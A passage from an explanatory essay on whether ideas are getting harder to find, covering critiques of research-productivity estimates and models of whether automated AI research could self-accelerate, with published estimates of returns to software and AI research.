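| None | 18-fold | 0.19 | 5.2 |
| Count only the semiconductor share of each company's research | 8-fold | 0.14 | 7.2 |
| Assume half of that research now serves other devices | 4-fold | 0.09 | 10.9 |
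| Assume less talented researchers have a quarter as many ideas each | None | 0 | – |
| Assume older, more bureaucratic companies halve output again | Falls by half | −0.05 | – |

Only the eightfold figure rests on data, and it is one of Bloom and colleagues' own alternative estimates. The other steps are assumptions, and Guzey and colleagues themselves think it extremely unlikely that the number of researchers needed to double chip density stayed constant. In a reply printed with the critique, Bloom and colleagues asked whether anyone really believes that as many researchers of constant quality were working on Moore's law in 1975 as in 2005. This is a good defence of a positive β but not of the factor of 18, and even a modest correction raises r considerably.

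### Help from other fields

Some technologies improve largely because of research done elsewhere. The economist William Nordhaus traced the price of light over the centuries, but Bloom and colleagues left it out because better lighting drew on advances in fuels, electricity and materials, and no research budget covers them all. The cost of reading a human genome likewise fell partly because computers improved.

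Leaving out help from other fields makes the estimate of β too low. Suppose that gene sequencing improves by 50% a year while the research devoted to it grows by 10% a year. With λ equal to one, β appears to be 0.2 and r appears to be 5. Now suppose that computing improves by 30% a year, and that each 1% improvement in computing speeds up progress in sequencing by 0.5%. Computing then pushes up the growth rate of sequencing by 15% a year, on top of the 10% from more research. If that growth rate stayed constant, rising difficulty must have pulled it down by 25% a year, so β is 0.5 and r is 2. A company that doubled its own research would get much less progress than an r of 5 suggests.

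Guzey and colleagues point out that chip research depends on computers, since nobody could run a modern chip factory without them. If better chips make the next ones easier to design, the β for chips should include that help. Help from software, optics or materials science should be counted separately, and ignoring it makes the estimated β too low. Computing power is a similar outside input to AI research.

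### Less talented researchers

If the most able people go into research first, average ability falls as the profession expands. Effort then grows more slowly than the number of researchers, so an estimate of β based on headcounts is too high.

*Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research* (Ekerdt and Wu, 2024) estimates how large this effect has been in the United States. The number of researchers rose more than sixfold between 1960 and 2017, and their share of the labour force rose from 0.6% to 1.4%. To compare new recruits with existing researchers, Ekerdt and Wu looked at graduates who switched between research and other work. These switchers earned about 6% less than those who stayed in research, but about 17% more than those who stayed in other jobs. If switchers are close to indifferent between the two careers, the last person to enter research is less able than the average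 researcher.

Ekerdt and Wu combined this evidence with the widening spread of researchers' pay and concluded that average ability fell by 49%, mainly because many more people went to college. Without correcting for ability, they obtain a β of 1.8 for these years. The correction multiplies the model's predicted long-run growth rate by 1.85. Because that rate is inversely proportional to β, the corrected β is about 1, so falling ability accounts for almost half of the original estimate. A newer version of *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research* likewise reports in its abstract that, after correcting for ability, research productivity fell half as much as earlier studies reported.

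This part of the slowdown is temporary, because average ability stops falling once the share of people in research stops rising. But duplication keeps getting worse as long as the number of researchers grows.

Bloom and colleagues measure research effort by spending, which gives less weight to researchers who earn less, but dividing spending by an average wage can undo this correction. Suppose research employs 100 people who earn $100 each, and later 200 people who are half as able and earn $50 each. Spending is $10,000 both times, which is correct because total ability has not changed. Dividing by the average wage gives 100 researchers and then 200, so effort appears to double. The right divisor would be the wage of someone of fixed ability, which nobody observes directly.

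Guzey and colleagues doubt that pay closely reflects talent. In 1976 Steve Wozniak, who was about to co-found Apple, earned $25,000 a year at Hewlett-Packard, only 22% more than the average male graduate. Ekerdt and Wu infer ability from earnings, so if pay understates differences in talent, ability may have fallen by more than they estimate.

Some evidence does not depend on pay. A 2026 appendix by Ekerdt and Wu compares two long-running surveys of young Americans, which began in 1979 and 1997. Scientists and engineers in the later survey had lower and more widely spread scores on an aptitude test, while other workers' scores hardly changed. Inventors who first patented in the 2010s also received about 43% fewer citations than those who started in the 1980s, after adjusting for the year of the patent. Ekerdt and Wu acknowledge that the later inventors may have been less experienced or may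 have had more to learn. If they had more to learn, the decline would be part of β.

### Research that only keeps pace

Companies also do research to keep up with their rivals. Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025), in *The Rising Returns to R&D*, studied US manufacturers from 1976 to 2018 and found that the effect of research on a firm's productivity had risen sharply. But rivals' research had become more effective too, and innovations went out of date sooner. Ando and colleagues conclude that this faster obsolescence reduces research's contribution to productivity growth.

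Suppose that research spending quadruples while the share of it that merely replaces outdated technology rises from 20% to 60%. Spending on research that advances technology has then only doubled, so using total spending makes the estimate of β twice as high as it should be. Total spending is still the right measure of what growth costs under existing competition, but not of how hard discoveries are to make. If the replacement share stays constant, it has no effect on β. Duplication is a separate issue, because λ already allows for it.

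Crop research has a similar problem, because weeds and pests develop resistance to the chemicals farmers use. If yield growth slows from 2% to 1% a year while resistance subtracts one percentage point in both periods, the contribution of research falls by a third, from 3 points to 2, while measured growth falls by half. Guzey and colleagues don't estimate this effect, and a chapter published by the OECD cites evidence that pests or a changing climate cannot easily explain the slowdown in crop yields.

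### What productivity figures include

Guzey and colleagues show that total factor productivity (TFP) can be a poor measure of technological progress. US TFP fell by about 2% between 1973 and 1982. In the same years, the number of transistors on a leading chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000, crop yields rose by 16%, and life expectancy rose by 2.6 years. Averaging over several decades removes most of the effect of recessions, but some discrepancies last for decades. Italy's TFP was 5% lower in 2019 than in 1970, although its income per person had doubled.

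The misallocation of workers and capital is one lasting influence on measured productivity. Suppose two firms have 50 workers each, and one produces three units per worker while the other produces one. Together they make 200 units. If 25 workers move to the more productive firm, output rises to 250, and measured productivity rises by 25% without any new ideas. Better education also raises measured productivity without new ideas if the statistics count hours worked but not skills.

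When gains from better allocation inflate the growth of A, the estimate of β is too low. If these gains supplied a constant quarter of US productivity growth, technology grew by 1.2% a year instead of 1.6%, and β for the US economy is about 4 instead of 3. If allocation has been getting worse, as it may have in Italy, the estimate is too high.

Errors in measuring prices probably make estimates of β too high. Statisticians calculate real output by dividing spending by a price index, so they miss improvements that the index does not capture and almost entirely miss free services. Sales of the printed *Encyclopaedia Britannica* counted towards output until printing ended in 2012. Wikipedia has over 60 times as many articles but almost no revenue, so replacing *Britannica* with Wikipedia reduced measured output. If the official figures missed half a percentage point of growth every year, the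 US β would be about 2.3.

Measures for a single field can be just as debatable. Bloom and colleagues count prevention as progress against heart disease, which they measure by the death rate in the whole population, but not against cancer, which they measure by the survival of people who already have it. They chose the cancer measure because cancer deaths rose until the early 1990s, which they attributed to people living long enough to get cancer. Guzey and colleagues also argue that each extra year of life may take more ideas than the last, since the risk of death rises steeply with age. Under one version of that assumption, the productivity of medical research rose 1.2-fold between 1975 and 2006.

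### From research to patents, and from patents to growth

The ratio of productivity growth to research effort combines two steps, from research to ideas and from ideas to output. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026, first issued in 2025) examined the steps separately in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*. They linked US patents to Census Bureau records of private nonfarm employers from 1977 to 2021. Because patents vary in quality, they also counted citations by other firms and "breakthrough" patents, whose text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones.

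In these data, patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research rose to about 1.5 times their initial level. They fell among publicly listed companies, which supplied much of Bloom and colleagues' evidence on firms. Patenting had moved towards firms that samples of listed companies often miss. Manufacturers' share of patents fell from over 70% in the 1970s to 30% in the 2010s.

A firm's patents also became more responsive to its research. A 10% increase in accumulated research spending went with about 2.5% more patents in the late 1970s and almost 5% more in the 2010s. Fort and colleagues tested whether the average firm was patenting less than expected given its research. They found a clear long-run decline in only two of 18 versions of the test, though one of these used the most conventional measures, patents granted and research spending.

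The link from patents to growth did not weaken either. In 1977–82, if a firm's stock of patents grew ten percentage points faster than another's, its sales per worker grew 1.2 points more over the five years. By 2012–17 the difference was 3.7 points. The part of growth that patents did not explain, which the firms had in common, declined. Fort and colleagues suggest that ideas may be spreading less easily between firms, perhaps because large companies have become better at excluding rivals.

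The Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* argues that adding many AI researchers is the obvious remedy if falling gains per researcher are the main constraint on growth, but that it will help less if ideas are plentiful and fail to spread.

The study is limited because many ideas never become patents and patent offices change their standards. A firm may increase both its research and its patenting because it has spotted an opportunity, so the correlations do not prove cause and effect. The sales figures also leave out production abroad, where many US companies now make the goods they design.

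A more basic reason the title's claim does not contradict a positive β is that Fort and colleagues define research productivity as patents per dollar, which is an absolute gain rather than a percentage one. In their equation, a firm's patents depend on its own research and on the economy's stock of ideas raised to the power 1 − β. If that stock grows while patents for a given amount of research stay flat, then 1 − β is zero and β is one. In Romer's model, where β is zero, patents per researcher should rise in proportion to the stock. If the stock tripled while patents per unit of research rose 1.5-fold, β would be about 0.6. If patents measure ideas, the findings are therefore evidence against a β well above one, but they are compatible with percentage growth getting harder. Fort and colleagues note that more research predicts more patents, but not necessarily faster growth in the stock of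 patents.

### One output series, two values of β

The choice of effort series can matter as much as any statistical choice. Suppose technology grows by 1.5% a year for 40 years and λ is one. One economist counts researchers and finds a sixfold rise. Another adjusts the same count for a halving of average ability and for a rise in purely defensive research from 10% to 27% of the total, and finds that effort rose only roughly 2.5-fold.

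| | Headcount | Adjusted effort |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of effort, % a year | 4.5 | 2.25 |
| β | 3 | 1.5 |
| r | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Eventual gain in A from doubling effort | 26% | 59% |
| Years until growth halves if effort stops rising | 22 | 44 |

Both economists fit the past data perfectly, but they disagree by a factor of two about how quickly growth would fade without more researchers, and by even more about what doubling research would achieve.

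### What holds under any reasonable measure

A post on the blog Nintil argues that Bloom and colleagues' result is the same whichever measure of research one chooses. For the whole economy, the sign of β does stay the same. Productivity grew by 1.8% a year in the 1930s and by 1.0% in the 2000s, while research effort rose 23-fold. If research productivity had stayed constant, growth in the 2000s would have been about 42% a year, or 21% if researchers' average ability had halved. Free websites and misallocation are too small to explain the gap between either figure and 1.0%.

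The case that research productivity has fallen is weaker over shorter periods and with broader measures of effort. In Fort and colleagues' data, research spending roughly tripled over four decades, but the total payroll of all firms, their broadest measure of effort, did not quite double. By that measure, research productivity could have stayed constant only if growth had almost doubled unnoticed, which is unlikely but not absurd. But total payroll is a poor measure of research effort because it includes the pay of cashiers and drivers.

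Excluding the figure for Intel alone, Bloom and colleagues' estimates of research effort on chips give a β between 0.14 and 0.22 and an r between about 4.6 and 7.2. It is therefore fairly safe to conclude that β for chip density is small and positive, though help from other fields could make the true value larger. The sign is less certain for cotton, where it depends on whether pesticide research counts, and for medicine, where it depends on how one counts both research and extra years of life.

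Estimates of β for the whole economy vary widely. Bloom and colleagues estimate 3.1, while Ekerdt and Wu estimate 1.8 before adjusting for ability and about 1 afterwards. The earlier values they list range from about 0.1, in Michael Peters's study of refugees in postwar Germany, to 20, the highest Jones considered in 2002. Even if β is between 1 and 3.1, the returns to research could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 1, and we cannot tell from the data whether a given team's absolute gains shrink or stay the same as technology advances.

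## When automated research would speed itself up

In the cases so far, people did the research, and effort grew only as fast as companies and governments could pay for more researchers. If AI systems did all the research on AI, each improvement in their software would also add to research effort. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine cleverer than any person could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. Cunningham and colleagues reply that it may not, because better designs may also get harder to find. In the simplest case, the two exponents of the Jones equation determine which effect is stronger.

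### The condition

Suppose that AI systems do all AI research on a fixed stock of hardware, c. Let A be the software efficiency of running them, so that when A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Research effort S is then c · A. Substituting this into the Jones equation, as in Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, gives

growth rate of A = θ · (c · A)^λ · A^(−β) = θ · c^λ · A^(λ−β)

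Only A changes on the right-hand side. When A rises by 1%, the extra researchers raise its growth rate by λ%, while the greater difficulty of finding new ideas lowers it by β%. Growth therefore speeds up if λ is larger than β, stays constant if they are equal, and slows if λ is smaller. Since r = λ/β, it speeds up when r is above one.

The same result follows from the meaning of r, because every doubling of A now also doubles research effort. If r is 1.2, one doubling of effort leads to 1.2 more doublings, and progress accelerates. If r is 0.8, it leads to only 0.8 more, and progress slows down.

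Ideas can therefore get harder to find while progress still accelerates, which is impossible with a fixed number of human researchers.

### Direction and speed

The ratio r determines only whether growth in A speeds up or slows down. How quickly it does so depends on the difference λ − β, because each doubling of A takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before.

Suppose λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, so that r is 1.2, and the first doubling takes a year. Each doubling then takes 93% as long as the last. The first ten take about seven and a half years, the next ten less than four, and the ten after that less than two. Because the doubling times shrink by a constant factor, infinitely many doublings fit into about 15 years, and A becomes infinite in the model at the end of that time. If β is 0.75 instead, r is 0.8 and each doubling takes 11% longer than the last.

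The table shows how much the speed can vary for the same r. Its last two columns are in multiples of the first doubling time.

| λ | β | r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for ten doublings | Time until A is infinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.75 | 1.2 | 90% | 6.5 | 10 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 93% | 7.5 | 15 |
| 0.3 | 0.25 | 1.2 | 97% | 8.6 | 29 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 100% | 10 | Never |
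| 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.8 | 111% | 16.7 | Never |

Because steady historical trends reveal only r, even a reliable estimate of r above one would leave the speed of the acceleration open.

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) work through a faster case. They use a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, the averages of earlier estimates for three fields of AI, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the last. If the first takes 4.5 months, roughly how long training efficiency has recently taken to double, progress becomes ten times as fast as today within about a year and a half.

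This calculation starts from today's pace, but automation could also make research effort jump. Suppose companies could suddenly run the equivalent of 100 times as many researchers. With a λ of 0.6, growth would at first be about 16 times as fast. If β is 0.75, growth would then slow, but A would rise 100-million-fold before growth returned to its old rate. So even with an r below one, which rules out self-sustaining acceleration, automation could produce a long burst of very fast progress.

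### What the condition assumes

The derivation assumes that AI does all the research, since any part that only people can do might slow the rest. It also treats thinking as the only input, although AI researchers need computing power for experiments too. Epoch AI warns that the simple model overstates the case for acceleration if experiments matter and better software does not greatly reduce the computing power they need. But the assumption of fixed hardware is cautious, because research effort would grow faster than A if companies kept adding chips.

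As with chip density, the threshold of one applies only if doubling A doubles research effort. That is a natural assumption if A measures how efficiently a model runs, but much of the evidence on AI is about how efficiently models are trained. Better training methods make researchers more capable rather than more numerous. Suppose that doubling A is as useful as multiplying the number of researchers by 2^m. Effort is then proportional to A^m, and the growth rate varies as A^(mλ−β). Progress accelerates if r is above 1/m, so the threshold is 2 if m is 0.5 and 0.5 if m is 2.

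Chan and colleagues set m to one for training efficiency and call this assumption potentially questionable. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, puts m at about 2, based on small machine-learning experiments, which suggest 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggest 2.5. The same measured r could be above or below the threshold, depending on which value of m is used.

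Finally, the exponents have to stay constant, even though A may rise a thousandfold or more. Chan and colleagues note that economists have tested these equations on growth of a few per cent a year, far below the rates in an intelligence explosion. If λ falls as AI researchers duplicate more of each other's work, or β rises as the best ideas run out, acceleration could start and then stop, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt.

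### Infinity and ceilings

When r is above one, the simplest model predicts infinite technology on a definite date. In Chan and colleagues' example, that date comes about two months after progress has become ten times as fast. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field expects technology to become infinite. The equation must stop describing the real process before then, because it leaves out limits that would slow progress. For example, some problems have to be solved in sequence, and hardware can run only so fast.

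A model can still be useful before it breaks down. Exponential growth often describes the start of a process that later levels off, such as a population filling a new habitat. Accelerating growth might likewise describe AI progress well for a short time, during which capabilities could span a very large range. In the example with a first doubling time of one year, A rises a millionfold in the first 11 of the 15 years.

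A measure can also go to infinity just because of how it is defined. The average time between a machine's mistakes becomes infinite when its reliability reaches 100%. Ord uses this example to show that a measure of AI ability could go to infinity while the system remained worse than people at other tasks.

Software efficiency must have a ceiling, since no program running on a pocket calculator could match a top scientist. As A approaches that ceiling, r has to fall below one. Ord distinguishes several possible ceilings. The best neural network might be far less capable than the best possible program on the same chips, and training data might lack information about some subjects. Progress might also stall earlier because of flaws in the AI that started it. An intelligence explosion could therefore end well short of the limits of intelligence.

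Forethought models the ceiling by lowering r by the same amount with each doubling of A, until r is zero at the ceiling. If r starts at 1.2, it reaches one after a sixth of the doublings available at the start, and progress slows from then on. If r starts at 2.4, progress accelerates for the first 58% of the doublings. Forethought acknowledges that this rule could easily be wrong in either direction. Returns might collapse far from the ceiling, or stay high until A is within a factor of ten of it.

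### How far and how fast

Davidson and Houlden used this model to estimate how much progress automation would bring. They imagine replacing each human researcher at an AI company with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. After that, they hold the company's hardware fixed. They also hold experimental compute fixed, so the λ in their simulation measures how progress responds to extra AI labour alone. They ran the simulation many times with inputs drawn at random from the ranges in the table.

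| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2-fold | 8-fold | 32-fold |
| r at the start | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| λ for AI labour | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Distance to the ceiling, in years of recent AI progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |

In about 60% of the runs, a single year contained at least three years of AI progress, and in about 20% it contained at least ten. A year of progress here means a year of combined gains from software and computing power at the recent rate. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of those gains to software, so three years of progress from software alone requires six years' worth of software improvements.

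These results depend heavily on the initial speed-up. If software progress became six times as fast, one year would bring three years' worth of AI progress even with no further acceleration. Davidson and Houlden spread the initial speed-up evenly over a logarithmic scale, which puts 60% of the probability above six. With every input at its middle value, progress speeds up by only about another 30% before it starts to slow. The three-year result therefore comes mostly from the assumed initial speed-up, while r affects how long the fast progress lasts.

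The inputs are largely judgements. The estimate of the initial speed-up draws on surveys of a few AI researchers and on rough calculations, which gave answers from 5-fold to 417-fold for somewhat different kinds of AI. The chance that progress accelerates at all is also about 60%. It comes directly from the range chosen for r, 58% of which lies above one on a logarithmic scale.

Davidson and Houlden based their middle value of r on an estimate of 1.4 for the training efficiency of image-recognition software. They doubled it because training gains also make AI more capable, which is the m of 2 described above. They then raised it for improvements made after training and lowered it for fixed hardware and the approaching ceiling, ending at 1.2. If they had used the 1.7 from the machine-learning experiments instead of 2, the result would have been about 1.0, and the figure of 2.5 would have given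 about 1.5. The evidence for this one adjustment is therefore too weak to show whether r is above the threshold.

The distance to the ceiling is even less certain. Davidson and Houlden assume that training the first fully automated researcher takes about 10,000 times as much computation as a human brain uses in a lifetime of learning. They add guesses about how far AI could surpass the brain, for instance by learning from better data, and arrive at a range of 6 to 16 further tenfold improvements in training efficiency. That is far more than anyone has measured. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, whom they cite, doubt that a software explosion would last beyond a single tenfold improvement.

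Forethought describes the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and puts little faith in the exact numbers. A version in which AI gradually speeds up research before full automation gives a similar chance of three years of progress in one year, but raises the chance of ten years of progress in one year from about 17% to 32%. This version also starts with a higher r and a more distant ceiling, since less of the easy progress has already happened. The simulation is most useful for showing which inputs matter, since its probabilities are only as reliable as the ranges chosen for those inputs.

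### Hardware and the wider economy

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes three feedback loops, in which AI could write better software, design better chips, or help produce more chips. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives the software loop about a 50% chance of being able to sustain acceleration by itself, the chip technology loop 65%, and the chip production loop 80%.

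Loops can also accelerate progress together when none could alone. Suppose AI does all the research on both software and chips, and let H be the computing power that a fixed budget buys. Research effort is then proportional to A · H, so its growth rate is the sum of the growth rates of A and H. If effort grows by 1% a year, A tends to grow by software's r in percent, and H by hardware's r. If r is 0.6 in each field, effort then grows by 1.2% a year instead of 1%, so progress accelerates. The threshold therefore applies to the sum of the two returns, which can exceed one even if neither r does.

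Economic output can add another loop if better technology makes the economy richer, since companies can then buy more chips and fund more research. Suppose that r is 0.4 for software and 0.3 for hardware, and that each 1% of extra research effort eventually pays for another 0.4% of chips. The total is 1.1, which is just enough for acceleration, although no two of these loops would be enough by themselves.

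*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) derives a general condition for networks of many sectors, where research and automation in one sector make research in others more productive. Growth accelerates if the technological and economic feedback loops together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI, the model reaches infinity within six years when software research is fully automated along with 5% of the work in other sectors. Tasks that are hard to automate do not prevent this as long as automation advances fast enough.

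Like other infinities in these models, this one marks a time by which the equations must have stopped being accurate. The simulation also assumes that software research is already fully automated. Its more robust conclusion is that finding r to be below one for software would not rule out acceleration for AI as a whole. Epoch AI likewise notes that acceleration through software alone requires much stronger conditions than acceleration through software and hardware together.

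The loops differ greatly in speed. A company can use improved software in its own research almost immediately, whereas better hardware usually requires years of manufacturing and construction. Chan and colleagues therefore focus on software in the near term. A slow loop could still keep progress accelerating after software alone runs into diminishing returns.

### Growth after the threshold

In the Jones equation with constant exponents, accelerating progress always reaches infinity in finite time. Ord shows that this is a special property of the equation. If A grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next, 30% in the one after that, and so on, its growth rate would rise forever, but A would always be finite.

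Ord considers this milder kind of acceleration more likely, because improvements arrive in rounds. Researchers have to design, train and test a new AI before it can help to build the next one. If the length of a round, which Ord calls the generation time, can't fall below some minimum, only a finite number of rounds fit into any period, so A stays finite however much each round adds.

Suppose that each round doubles A and takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first round takes six months, infinitely many rounds would fit into five years. But if no round can take less than a month, rounds reach that minimum after a little over four years. From then on, A doubles every month, so its growth rate is extremely high but no longer rising.

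Ord thinks AI progress might go through several phases of this kind. It would start at the steady pace of human research, then speed up as automation shortens each round. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, growth would continue at a high but constant rate until A approaches a ceiling and levels off. Ord adds that even a constant tenfold speed-up could be dangerous, since it would produce a decade of progress every year.

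Forethought tested whether the need to train new models would change its results. In this test, some software improvements go towards shortening training runs, so that training keeps up with research. The probabilities hardly changed. But the formula has no minimum length for a training run, so the test does not resolve Ord's objection.

The number of researchers who can usefully work at once may also be limited. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of a factory that makes robots. However many engineers join the team, they cannot double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, build and test improvements one after another. But in the Jones equation, enough researchers can produce any rate of progress as long as λ is above zero.

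Better tools can raise the limit. For example, an accurate simulation of the factory would let engineers test many changes at once. If the limit rises at least as fast as research effort, the usual condition still holds. If it rises somewhat more slowly, progress may still accelerate, but less sharply. If it rises only fast enough to support steady exponential growth, automation makes progress faster without making it accelerate indefinitely. In Trammell's model, an r above one is therefore necessary but not sufficient for an explosion on fixed inputs.

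Measuring r early in automation would not settle the matter either, because, as Ord points out, whether growth reaches infinity depends on how returns behave at every later level of A, not just at the levels already observed. An r above one is still some evidence for an explosion, and an r below one is some evidence against it. Ord recommends also tracking how r changes and how far companies can shorten each round, and suggests that governments require AI companies to report their generation times.

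## Estimates for software and for AI

Researchers have estimated the returns to research, r, for a chess program, several other kinds of software and AI models. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli 2026) lists published estimates with central values from about 0.8 to 4. All are well above the 0.32 for the US economy, but most have ranges that include one, the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration. Much of the disagreement comes from what researchers count as software progress, which alone can move r from 0.1 to 2.7.

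### A chess program with good records

Stockfish is an open-source chess program and one of the strongest in the world. Its developers estimate how many points each new version gains on the Elo scale, which rates chess players. They have also found that doubling the program's computing time adds about 99 points. Erdil and colleagues used these figures to calculate A, the efficiency of running the program. If a new version is 99 points stronger, it can match the old one in half the time, so A has doubled.

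The measure of research effort is the number of tests of proposed changes that the project completed each day. The data include 255 measurements of A between 2013 and 2024. The two series rise in step in the US productivity data but not here, so both exponents can be estimated. The estimated β is 0.48 (standard error 0.07) and the estimated λ is 0.39 (standard error 0.08). These give an r of 0.83 (standard error 0.15), with a 95% range of about 0.53 to 1.12.

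If AI research had these exponents and AI systems did all of it, progress would slow gradually, with each doubling of A taking about 6% longer than the one before.

The evidence that testing drives progress is also better than the evidence for US research. If tests had no effect, adding them to the model would improve the fit this much only about 0.4% of the time. Erdil and colleagues then fitted the models with and without tests to the first 80% of the data and checked them against the rest. The later progress was about 16 times as probable under the model with tests, a modest advantage. They chose the 80% cut-off to include in the first part a sudden jump in 2020, when Stockfish began using a small neural network to judge positions.

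The simpler method of dividing A's average growth (55% a year) by the average growth in tests (23% a year) would have given an r of 2.4, putting Stockfish far above the threshold instead of slightly below it.

Epoch AI gives this estimate more weight than its other software estimates because its data are the best, and regards it as weak evidence against an explosion. Another advantage is that A measures running efficiency, which the condition for acceleration requires. But a chess program is very different from a general AI model, and the number of tests measures experimental compute more than researchers' thinking.

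### Software with a single growth rate

For four other kinds of software, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of progress over several years. They combined this rate with the number of people who had published on the subject and used Bayesian inference to find a range for r. The table's figures for growth in authors follow from the simple growth ratios they also report.

| Software | What A measures | Doubling time of A | Growth in authors, % a year | Median r | 90% range |
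|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision, 2012–2022 | Training efficiency | 9 months | 89 | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, 2015–2019 | How little practice a program needs | 11 months | 58 | 1.6 | 0.5–3.7 |
| SAT solvers, 1997–2018 | Running efficiency | 2 years | 9 | 3.5 | 1.3–6.9 |
| Linear programming, 1998–2018 | Running efficiency | 6.3 years | 8 | 1.1 | 0.2–3.1 |

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error. A SAT solver looks for values of the variables that make a logical formula true. Linear programming finds the best plan, such as the cheapest delivery schedule, under a set of constraints.

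SAT solvers improved much more slowly than computer vision, yet their r is more than twice as high, because r depends on how fast progress is relative to the growth in effort. The number of people publishing on SAT grew by 9% a year, while the number publishing on computer vision almost doubled every year.

The SAT estimate is also the easiest to doubt. Erdil and colleagues inferred its two-year doubling time rather than measuring average progress directly. They relied on a study that found algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware, and assumed that hardware speed had doubled every two years. Their count of authors covers everyone who published on the SAT problem, which would include theorists who never worked on a solver.

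Because there is only one growth rate for each field, the prior strongly influences the results. Under the prior that Erdil and colleagues chose, unexpectedly slow progress counts partly as evidence of low returns. They warn that the results are also sensitive to the choice of input, and that they had too little data to choose between inputs statistically.

Computer vision and reinforcement learning are the closest of the four to modern AI, but their figures measure the efficiency of training models, not of running them. The threshold of one therefore does not apply exactly to them, as Epoch AI cautions.

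### Estimates for AI models

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), tried to estimate r for AI software as a whole. They defined A broadly, as the amount of intellectual work that AI systems can do on fixed hardware. A more capable model therefore counts as progress even if it needs as much compute to run as the old one.

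No single data series measures this, so they began with narrower evidence, including the estimate of 1.4 for computer vision. They also made a rough calculation for algorithms in general. The median algorithm became 28% more efficient each year on large problems, while US programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by about 7% a year, which gives an r of 4. They call the assumptions behind this figure questionable.

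They then raised their estimate for two reasons. Techniques such as fine-tuning a model after its main training, or running it faster, multiply the gains from better training and might raise r by up to a factor of two. New capabilities that efficiency figures don't measure might double it again. Their best guess was an r of about 1 to 4. They lowered this to between 0.5 and 2 for the case where hardware is fixed, because researchers could not keep increasing the number of experiments they run.

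These ranges are judgements, not confidence intervals. The two adjustments matter as much as the data, and they raise the growth of A without changing the growth of S. If the number of people working on fine-tuning and similar techniques grew faster than the number working on computer vision, r should rise by less than these adjustments imply.

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r for language models and computer vision in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. They also used Bayesian inference, but measured research effort by the number of papers. They found an r of 1.89 for language models, with a 90% range of 1.07 to 3.21, and 1.26 for computer vision, with a range of 0.73 to 2.09.

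They also measured effort by OpenAI's staff and computing power since late 2022. By this measure, effort grew about 3.2-fold a year while training efficiency grew about threefold, so r was just below one, roughly half their original estimate for language models.

Ho and Whitfill give several reasons to distrust their own figures. Counting only papers on language models leaves out ideas from other fields, such as the computer vision work that inspired a technique in the Transformer, the design behind most language models. Counting only OpenAI's staff and chips leaves out academic research, which has probably grown more slowly than research at companies. Including it would raise r. For output, they had only an average growth rate, so they had to assume that progress was steady, although models that reason at length before answering may have sped it up.

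Cunningham and colleagues make a simpler calculation. They assume that training efficiency and research effort both triple every year, which gives an r of one. They describe their calibration as very rough.

Tadepalli's estimate, from October 2026, is the newest and is for running efficiency. Tadepalli divided a pooled rate of efficiency growth by the growth in staff at leading AI companies, which gave an r of 1.07. Tadepalli also repeated the calculation 200,000 times with inputs drawn at random from plausible ranges. The 95% range was 0.45 to 2.52, and r exceeded one in 56% of the draws. In Tadepalli's model, acceleration requires both that r exceed one and that AI take over research tasks quickly enough.

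### What counts as more efficient AI

Tadepalli's r is a ratio of two growth rates, and its value depends heavily on how efficiency is measured. Staff numbers at leading AI companies have grown about 2.4-fold a year since late 2022 (86% a year with continuous compounding), which means they double every 9.7 months. If growth is steady, r is 9.7 months divided by the time efficiency takes to double.

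| Measure of efficiency | Years covered | Growth a year | Doubling time | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training gains that do not depend on scale | 2012–2023 | 1.09-fold | 8 years | 0.10 |
| Tadepalli's pooled figure | Mixed | 2.5-fold | 9 months | 1.07 |
| Pretraining computation | 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold | 8.4 months | 1.15 |
| Price of running a model, adjusted for hardware | 2024–2025 | 3.2-fold | 7.1 months | 1.36 |
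| All software improvements together | Recent | 10-fold | 3.6 months | 2.7 |
| Training computation needed to catch up | 2023–2025 | 16- to 60-fold | 2 to 3 months | 3.2–4.8 |

Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Epoch AI's 2024 study of 231 models, found that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance in pretraining halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% range of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This corresponds to an r between 0.7 and 2.1. The study is now mainly of historical interest because its data end in 2023 and leave out the later stages of training, which have since become much more important.

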